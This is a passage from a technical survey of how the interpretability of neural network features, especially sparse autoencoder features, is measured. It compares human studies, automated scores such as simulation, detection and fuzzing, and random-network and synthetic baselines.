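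In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps. They repeated the task for two of Zimmermann's networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B/32. Borowski's participants may have stayed near chance without examples because they didn't have the least activating images either, so they couldn't use elimination.

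The two baselines change the comparison between the networks:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative examples | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60% | 53% |
| Points above the baseline | 23 | 27 |

ResNet-50 appeared three points easier to understand, but it is four points behind when measured from its own baseline. The latest version of the paper gives the second baseline as 53.6%, which narrows the gap slightly but still leaves ResNet-50 behind.

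However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. Suppose instead that participants who understand a unit always answer correctly, and that the rest score the same as people shown uninformative examples. The share who understand is then (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The two models tie on this measure, with 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 27/47, or 57.4%, for ViT-B/32. Each baseline also has a margin of error of about two points. The control experiment gives good reason to distrust ResNet-50's original lead, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

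It also weakens the comparison of all nine networks. If baselines can differ by seven points, networks with similar raw scores could still differ in how well people understood their units.

### Pointing to features and describing them

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination, and used them to compare six vision transformers, a common type of image network. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from photographs with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which developers train broadly and reuse for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

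The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each network. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to the network's classification, which gave them about 500 to 1,300 different features per network. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responds in those photographs. In the localizability task, they then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. The score comes from the new photograph's heatmap and ranges from 0 for the least active spot to 1 for the most active, with 0.5 for a spot with average activity.

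Other clicks depend on how much of the photograph is less active than the spot clicked. Suppose 70% of the photograph has below-average activity. A click on a spot more active than 91% of the photograph scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.85

and a click on a spot more active than only 35% of it scores

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.35) / 0.70 = 0.25.

In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks average 0.5 for every feature. That is true only if exactly half of the photograph is below average. In this example, 30% of random clicks land on above-average spots and score 0.75 on average, while the other 70% average 0.25, so the overall average is 0.40. The average is even lower for a feature that responds only in a small spot, so scores for different features are not quite comparable. But this puts features with small, concentrated responses at a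 disadvantage, and they still did best in the study.

In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers called this task nameability in the earlier version of the paper and semanticity in the later one. They used CLIP, which can measure how well a text matches an image, to compare each description with the most active parts of the nine photographs. A description paired with another feature's images scores 0.19 on average. The researchers also measured how similarly different people described the same feature.

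| Network | Localizability (out of 100) | Match between description and images | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every measure except confidence. The result for ViT-S, a smaller network, is less clear because it led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point on localizability and fell behind both when the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap.

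People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet on the table's three performance measures DINOv2 came last for localizability and agreement, and second to last for how well the descriptions matched the images. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. The differences in confidence are small, though, and participants rated their confidence in their descriptions, not their clicks. With the other heatmaps, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last.

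### How much six networks can tell us

The study has thousands of responses, but its comparisons between networks rest on only six data points, one per network. Localizability has a correlation of 0.84 with how well descriptions match the images. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that both tasks measure the same property. They may be right, but with so few networks the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.98.

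The same problem affects their claim that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. The correlation between localizability and accuracy at classifying photographs was −0.48, with an interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. That interval is compatible with no relationship, but also with a strong trade-off in which more accurate networks are harder to understand.

The best predictor was locality, or how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with the match between descriptions and images. This makes sense, because a feature that responds to one spot gives people something definite to point at and name. Some of the relationship could come from the method, because the researchers used heatmaps both to measure locality and to score the clicks. But they didn't use heatmaps to score agreement between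 descriptions, and that agreement still correlated with locality at 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among the single units in their study and found no reliable one.

The description task has its own weakness, because the answers are scored by a model, CLIP. CLIP is also one of the six networks in the comparison, so its scores might be biased towards descriptions of its own features. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the descriptions again with six other models. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last, even when SigLIP was the scorer. CLIP's rank was less stable, and fell from third to fifth with one of the scorers. The scores measure only whether the words match the pictures, so they can't confirm that a description is correct. For example, "bicycle" would match pictures of bicycles even if the feature responds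 only to the wheels.

### Predicting what a whole model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict a model's answers. One of their models judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited version of the input.

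A student who judges the film reviews correctly will often match a good model's answers without understanding the model. The researchers prevented this in the forward test by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

Explanations made a clear difference in only two of 20 overlapping comparisons. A method called LIME, which lists the parts of an input that most influenced the answer, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points. Explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. One comparison in 20 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so these gains need to be replicated. Most margins of error were close to 10 points, so the study could have missed useful improvements.

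Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether students answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The students rated explanations of single answers, not of SAE features, but the result is another reason to doubt that ratings can replace testing people on a task.

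In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether people who can predict a model's output can also catch its errors. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw how much each fact added to the price.

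People who saw the inside of the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact formula, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see this figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. An explanation can therefore help people predict what a model will do while making them worse at noticing its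 errors.

Later studies have also found uneven benefits. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested, with 1,150 participants, explanations that highlight the important parts of an input. Their usefulness varied widely across three realistic situations.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a study in which people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger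 model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers had varied the question.

Researchers now often use language models in place of human participants, but these models can score well without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the possible answers. The models still predicted more than 70% of another model's answers on several datasets. Hiding the names stops this shortcut but creates another. An "explanation" that only revealed the hidden names beat every real method in the comparison. People could take both shortcuts too, so a study with human participants needs the same controls.

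### From features to the whole model

Someone could score perfectly on every feature task and still not understand the network. The tasks test whether people know what activates a feature, but not whether they know what the network does with it. An SAE also captures only part of a network's activity. The one for ViT-B, which had the best localizability score, accounts for about 72% of the variation in the network's last layer. A person who understood all its features would still be missing the rest, and everything that happens in earlier layers.

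Small misunderstandings also add up. Suppose an output depends on ten features, and a person has a 90% chance of understanding each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of understanding all ten correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The apartment experiments offer more direct evidence. The eight-fact formula was far simpler than any neural network, and every part of it was easy to understand, such as a set number of dollars for each bathroom or each square foot. Yet people who could see all eight parts predicted the formula's output less accurately than any other group, including those who saw none of the parts.

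Researchers have worked out how some groups of features produce a particular behaviour. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of these successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They don't show whether people could follow what a model does in the varied situations where it is used.

Understanding a few features may still be enough to answer a specific question, such as why a network mistook a turtle for a rock. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same mistakes, give only one group the features involved, and ask both to predict which other photographs the network will get wrong. If the group with the features does no better, high scores for those features are little help in predicting the network's errors.

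## Automated interpretability scores and their agreement with people

Researchers score features automatically by having software do tasks much like those people would do. These scores are useful only if they agree with what people can work out, and the evidence that they do is much better for some scores than for others.

### From activating texts to a score

The method began with single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

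Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model and its SAE on a large collection of text, and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even so, about 15% of the features in one large SAE never became active.
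2. Give a second language model, the explainer, some texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked. Paulo and colleagues used 40 texts of 32 tokens each. The explainer writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new texts to a judge, which is also a language model, and have it predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity. The closer the match, the higher the score.

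A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer described it badly, or that the judge misapplied a good description. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

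The three most common scores differ in what the judge predicts. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

In detection, the judge decides whether each text activates the feature at all. Korznikov and colleagues' sorting test is a detection test.

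In fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In some texts, the software deliberately marks the wrong tokens.

Suppose a feature responds to "stop" in "Please don't stop singing". In simulation, a judge should predict a high number for "stop" and zero for the other words. In detection, it should answer yes for the whole sentence. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "stop" is marked and no if "singing" is marked.

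Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $3,600 by simulation, $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection.

The same explanation can score high on one method and low on another. One feature responds to certain linking verbs, such as "is" in "this is needed", and its explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but the explanation was too vague about which sentences they occur in. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

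### Ten texts and two wrong explanations

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. This is what a judge would predict for ten short texts if it applied each explanation correctly:

| Text | Feature active? | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
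|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop singing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| We don't stop for lunch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They don't stop at the border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rain won't stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| She won't stop calling | Yes | Yes | No |
| He waited at the bus stop | No | Yes | No |
| Stop the car | No | Yes | No |
| The soup is cold | No | No | No |
| I don't like Mondays | No | No | No |
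| Prices rose in March | No | No | No |

Both explanations get eight texts right, so both have a detection accuracy of 0.8, but the broad one's errors are all false positives and the narrow one's are all missed active texts. Recall, the share of active texts that are labeled active, is 1 for the broad explanation and 3/5, or 0.6, for the narrow one. Precision, the share of texts labeled active that are in fact active, is 5/7, or 0.71, for the broad explanation and 1 for the narrow one.

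Simulation scores the broad explanation slightly higher. If the feature responds equally strongly every time, the correlation over all 44 words is 0.82 for the broad explanation and 0.76 for the narrow one. Fuzzing would catch the broad explanation's mistake only if the software happened to mark "stop" in the bus stop or car sentence.

The choice of texts can hide either mistake. The broad explanation would get every text right if unrelated sentences replaced the ones about the bus stop and the car. The narrow explanation would also get every text right if all five active texts contained "don't stop".

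### Testing a feature without describing it

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) evaluate features without descriptions, to separate the quality of a feature from that of its description. In their first method, intruder detection, a judge receives five short texts with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the judge has to find the intruder, which does not activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

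Paulo and Belrose did the same task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, with about 10 to 20 questions per feature. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four texts were those that activated the feature most strongly. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

That is probably close to the highest correlation the data allow. With 15 questions, someone who would be right 64% of the time in the long run could easily score from 40% to 88%. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two annotators' results correlated at 0.87.

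The main limitation is that both annotators designed the test. A person can also find the intruder without fully understanding the feature. If four texts have "stop" marked and the fifth is about soup, a person can pick out the fifth without noticing "don't" or "won't". In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose called a feature interpretable if a person can "intuitively understand its meaning" and so tell active texts from inactive ones. The published version requires only that the person can tell them apart, which is closer to what the test measures.

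Their second method, embedding scoring, takes less compute. A small model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software checks whether a new activating text is more similar to other activating texts than to inactive ones. The score is 0.5 at chance and 1 if the similarities separate the two groups perfectly.

Ordinary embedding models do this poorly, probably because they can't interpret the marks around active tokens. With such a model, embedding scores correlated at only 0.42 with the human intruder results. After Paulo and Belrose trained the model on about 300 features of another network, the correlation rose to 0.78. They chose training features that had already scored well on fuzzing and detection, which may partly explain why embedding scores agree so closely with fuzzing (0.87). This choice explains the agreement with people less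 easily, because the training didn't use the human results.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task for image networks in which people choose which of two new photographs activates a unit. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, software trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are.

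For each new photograph, the software takes its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Suppose the right photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20, and the wrong one has 0.45 and 0.50, a difference of −0.05. The right photograph leads by 0.25. A formula converts this lead into a probability of choosing correctly:

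p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.25/0.16</sup>) ≈ 0.83

The score is the average probability over 20 such choices. The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier rather than a divisor, but if it were a multiplier, no unit could score above 0.66, whereas the researchers report averages of up to 0.99.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with existing human results for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation was 0.80 for single units. They estimated that even a perfect score would reach about 0.82, because 30 answers measure a unit's difficulty imprecisely.

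For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. Averaging over many units removes most of the noise, but the networks' averages barely differed on the standard version of the task. Two networks also appear under several test conditions, and differences between those conditions may account for much of the correlation.

The researchers also used the score to make predictions. They picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing extreme units makes a high correlation more likely.

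This is strong evidence that the score predicts people's accuracy on the task. But people can partly solve that task by elimination, and the score also uses the weakly activating examples that make elimination possible. The score and people's accuracy could therefore agree on a unit even if neither the software nor the people had identified what activates it.

### Ratings, tasks and other scores

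The agreement figures cannot be compared directly, because the people in each study did different things:

| Automated score | Compared with | Items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Ratings of explanations | 81 features | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Ratings of explanations | 81 features | 0.60 |
| Detection | Ratings of explanations | 81 features | 0.59 |
| Intruder detection | People finding intruders | 105 features | 0.83 |
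| Embedding scoring, after training | People finding intruders | 105 features | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | People finding intruders | 105 features | 0.77 |
| Detection | People finding intruders | 105 features | 0.48 |
| Machine Interpretability Score | People choosing photographs | 767 units | 0.80 |

The figures for ratings come from Paulo and colleagues, who had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well an explanation fits a text. A high correlation with these ratings shows only that explanations that look right to people tend to score higher. With 81 features, the 95% intervals for the correlations are wide, about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection.

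Similar average ratings are even weaker evidence of agreement. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o rate 100 features from 1 to 5. Most pairs of ratings differed by less than 2 points, and GPT-4o's ratings for their type of SAE averaged above 4.4. If nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, nearly all pairs will differ by at most one point, even if people and GPT-4o completely disagree about which features are clearer. A rank correlation would have tested whether they agree on that ordering.

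Some researchers compare a new score only with another automated one. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) reports a rank correlation of over 0.70 between its score and SAEBench, an established set of automated tests. The new score needs no language model as a judge, so it is a substitute for SAEBench that takes little compute, but the correlation is little evidence that it agrees with people. If score A has a correlation of 0.70 with score B, and B has a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of the same features, the correlation between A and the ratings could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.99.

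### Evidence borrowed from other models

Korznikov and colleagues report a detection score of 0.866 for their Sparse Transformer and 0.605 for an ordinary "dense" network. They did not test people on either network. They write that such scores align closely with human assessments, but the human evidence they cite, from Paulo and colleagues and the SAEBench paper, comes from other models.

Detection scores have correlations of 0.59 with ratings and 0.48 with people's success at finding intruders, so "closely" overstates the agreement. Those figures also come from SAE features, while Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons in a small network trained on children's stories, with GPT-4o-mini as explainer and judge.

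The large gap between the two networks' scores is the best argument for their conclusion. The 95% intervals are 0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse network and 0.55 to 0.65 for the dense one, and a dense network with as many neurons as the sparse one scored only 0.667. A score that ranks single neurons poorly can still detect a large difference between averages, provided its errors don't favour one network. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse network and found a specific concept for each. But they knew which network the neurons came from, and the inspection didn't require anyone to make predictions.

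A small human study could settle the question. People could do the intruder task for 50 neurons from each network, mixed together and unlabelled.

### Explanations based on the strongest examples

Explainers often receive only the texts that activate a feature most, so their descriptions can miss what the feature usually responds to. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds most strongly to "buffer", in the sense of something that separates or protects. The explainer described only that meaning when it received the strongest examples, but it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy when it received a sample of all the activating texts. Detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with the broader sample.

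The same problem may be why explanations in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) averaged a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The explanations reflected the strongest examples, often from one or a few languages, and missed weaker ones.

Sampling texts that activate a feature at every strength usually improves its explanation, but it can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, an explanation based on the strongest examples had an accuracy of 0.89. With a broader sample, the explainer wrote vaguely about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 0.54. Scoring takes few enough resources that researchers can generate both explanations, keep the better one and test it again on new texts.

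### Inactive texts that are too easy

Most features are active in fewer than one text in a thousand, so random inactive texts rarely resemble the active ones. Suppose a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and its explanation fits all of those texts plus an equal number of others. The explanation is wrong about half of the texts it fits, but a test with ten random inactive texts has only about a 1% chance of including one that shows the mistake.

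Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proposed two sanity checks for the formulas behind the scores. Both start with the inputs that match a correct explanation. The first removes about half of them at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The second adds about as many wrong inputs, as if it were too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both checks.

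The table shows how often the score fell noticeably for real neurons in language and image networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs.

| Formula | Half of the inputs removed | Wrong inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
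| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 formulas, including correlation and IoU, passed both checks. IoU divides the number of inputs that are both active and predicted to be active by the number that are either. In the ten-text example, it is 5/7 for the broad explanation, 3/5 for the narrow one and 1 for the correct one.

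Correlation fails when researchers calculate it from a mix of the strongest inputs and random ones, as they usually do in simulation. Detection with equal numbers of active and inactive texts has a similar weakness because its accuracy estimates balanced accuracy, which is still 0.9995 for the overly broad explanation in the one-in-a-thousand example.

Real explanations may not go wrong at random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the check for broad explanations with real broader categories. They treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable formula. Sample size is a bigger obstacle, since a random sample needs thousands of texts to include more than a few that activate a rare feature.

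Choosing harder inactive texts would take fewer resources. EleutherAI suggests using texts that activate features pointing in nearly the same direction as the one being tested, or replacing an active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which many explanations didn't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. But neighbouring features are often active together, so researchers have to check that texts chosen this way don't also activate the feature being tested.

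Using inactive texts that are easy to tell from active ones could also bias a comparison between networks. The Sparse Transformer uses 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer at a time, so an average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. Neurons in a dense network are usually active far more often. A rough description may be enough to sort the texts for a neuron that is rarely active but not for one that is often active, which would exaggerate the sparse network's advantage.

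How to interpret a score also depends on the proportion of inactive texts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that SAEBench draws 19 activating and 10 random texts for each feature and keeps 14 of the 29 for scoring. If all ten random texts are among the 14 and none activates the feature, a judge that always answers "none" is right 71% of the time. A score of 0.75 would then mean much less than it does in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where chance is 0.5.

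### Weak judges and misleading averages

A score also depends on the model used as the judge. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the small Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its results correlated with people's at 0.52. The correlations for the four stronger judges ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers can partly address this by using the same judge for everything they compare.

A judge could also be too good and find patterns that people can't see. Paulo and Belrose think this is unlikely, because people mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same features. This may not hold for more capable judges, so researchers should repeat the human comparison when they change the judge.

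Even with a good judge, an average can hide features that nobody understands. The Sparse Transformer's 0.866 could come from a judge that sorts about 87% of the texts correctly for every neuron, or from one that is always right for 73% of the neurons and guesses for the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues scored 835 image networks and found that, in some of them, one group of units scored well and another scored barely above chance. They therefore also compared the networks by their worst units.

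Finding the bad features takes more texts than estimating an average. With 20 texts per neuron, a judge that only guesses will get at least 15 (75%) right for about 2% of neurons, so some meaningless neurons will appear interpretable. With the 200 texts per feature that Paulo and colleagues used to compare explanations, guessing would almost never reach 75%.

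## Checking scores against random networks, known mechanisms and practical use

A score can agree perfectly with people and still give no information about what a network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a language model with random weights. One of the model's features responds to the word "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, academic papers or a driver's papers. Anyone could describe this feature after seeing a few examples, even though the model had never been trained on any text.

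Besides testing scores on random networks, researchers can test them on networks whose workings they already know. They can also check whether features with higher scores are more useful.

### Networks with random weights

Researchers first compared trained networks with randomly weighted ones in this way to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If both networks produce the same map, the map can't be evidence of anything learned in training.

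Heap and colleagues applied this test to SAE features. They used five language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that match the average and spread of the trained weights
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token
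- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

They trained SAEs on the layers of each version and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them by fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

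The trained and random models' scores overlapped in many settings, most clearly in the largest model. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. The noise control stayed near chance. The pattern was similar for detection scores and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. In one model, even SAEs too small to reconstruct the network's activity well got similar interpretability scores.

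The noise control shows that the procedure can produce low scores. But it also removes the consistent link between a word and the activity it causes, which a random network keeps.

### Why random networks have describable features

A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose a list of activations **x** is a combination of a few features out of many. In symbols, **x** = D**z**, where D holds the features' directions and **z** lists how active each one is. A layer that multiplies **x** by random weights W produces

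W**x** = (WD)**z**.

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves **z** the same. If an entry in **z** stood for "papers" before, it still does afterwards, and an SAE may be able to find it.

Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks could make their inputs easier to represent with a few features. They don't know whether preserving the inputs' structure or adding to it matters more in a full language model.

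This suggests a defence of the scores. A random network performs a basic computation, and an SAE may describe it faithfully. If so, a high score for the "papers" feature is correct because the feature has a simple description, but the score isn't evidence of learning.

A trained and a random model can have the same average score even if their features are very different, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that the features of trained models are meaningless. To look for differences, they measured token entropy, which is how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If p is each token's share of the feature's total activity in its strongest examples, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One with half its activity on "growth" and a quarter each on "development" and "business" has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2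 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. It was usually lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. In the random versions, features that responded to more kinds of token tended to have worse explanations.

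Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0, even though the network needs the previous word to compute the feature. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### When training did make a difference

In an earlier comparison, published in 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer language model than for a random one. This is consistent with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in their smallest model.

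In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a concept often corresponds to a rare word, which even a random network can keep separate. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not have to be rare or tied to one symbol. Karvonen and colleagues also checked features against the state of the board instead of asking whether a language model could describe them, so the different measures may explain part of the contrast.

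Both explanations imply that a random baseline must use the same kind of data, network size and score as the result it checks. A large gap in scores between trained and random versions of a small chess model doesn't validate a score for a large language model.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. They froze one of these at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

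The researchers scored 200 features from each SAE by detection, using equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In one comparison, the SAE with limited movement averaged 0.88 and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. They conclude that high scores alone do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The limit on movement was fairly loose, however. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where most pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular. A direction that started perpendicular to a meaningful one could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), so this SAE could still learn a good deal.

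Freezing the encoder is a harsher test because it fixes the pattern of activity that each feature responds to. Only about 30% of the features in that SAE scored above 0.7, which is more than one would expect if the features were meaningless, but far fewer than in the trained SAE. The experiment gives good reason to report random baselines, but the baseline that nearly matched the trained SAE was the one free to learn the most.

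### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can use random networks to show that a score responds to something other than learning, but not to confirm that a trained network's features are the right ones. They need a network whose mechanism they know to confirm that.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can check the program's source code to see what each part of the network does. Tracr's weights differ from those of a trained network, so InterpBench provides a collection of Tracr networks retrained to be more realistic. The retraining keeps each part's job the same and penalises contributions from parts that should play no role.

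*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a test set of 84 such networks with 163 labelled components. Language models explain the components, and the original programs provide the correct answers. Unlike detection or fuzzing, this tests whether an explanation correctly describes what the component does.

### Artificial data with known features

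Another approach is to generate artificial activations from chosen features and check whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues mixed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number to activate.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of these SAEs found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. With so many directions in so few dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct the same data in many ways. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

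In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Each of the four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore do well at its training task while missing most of what the researchers put into the data.

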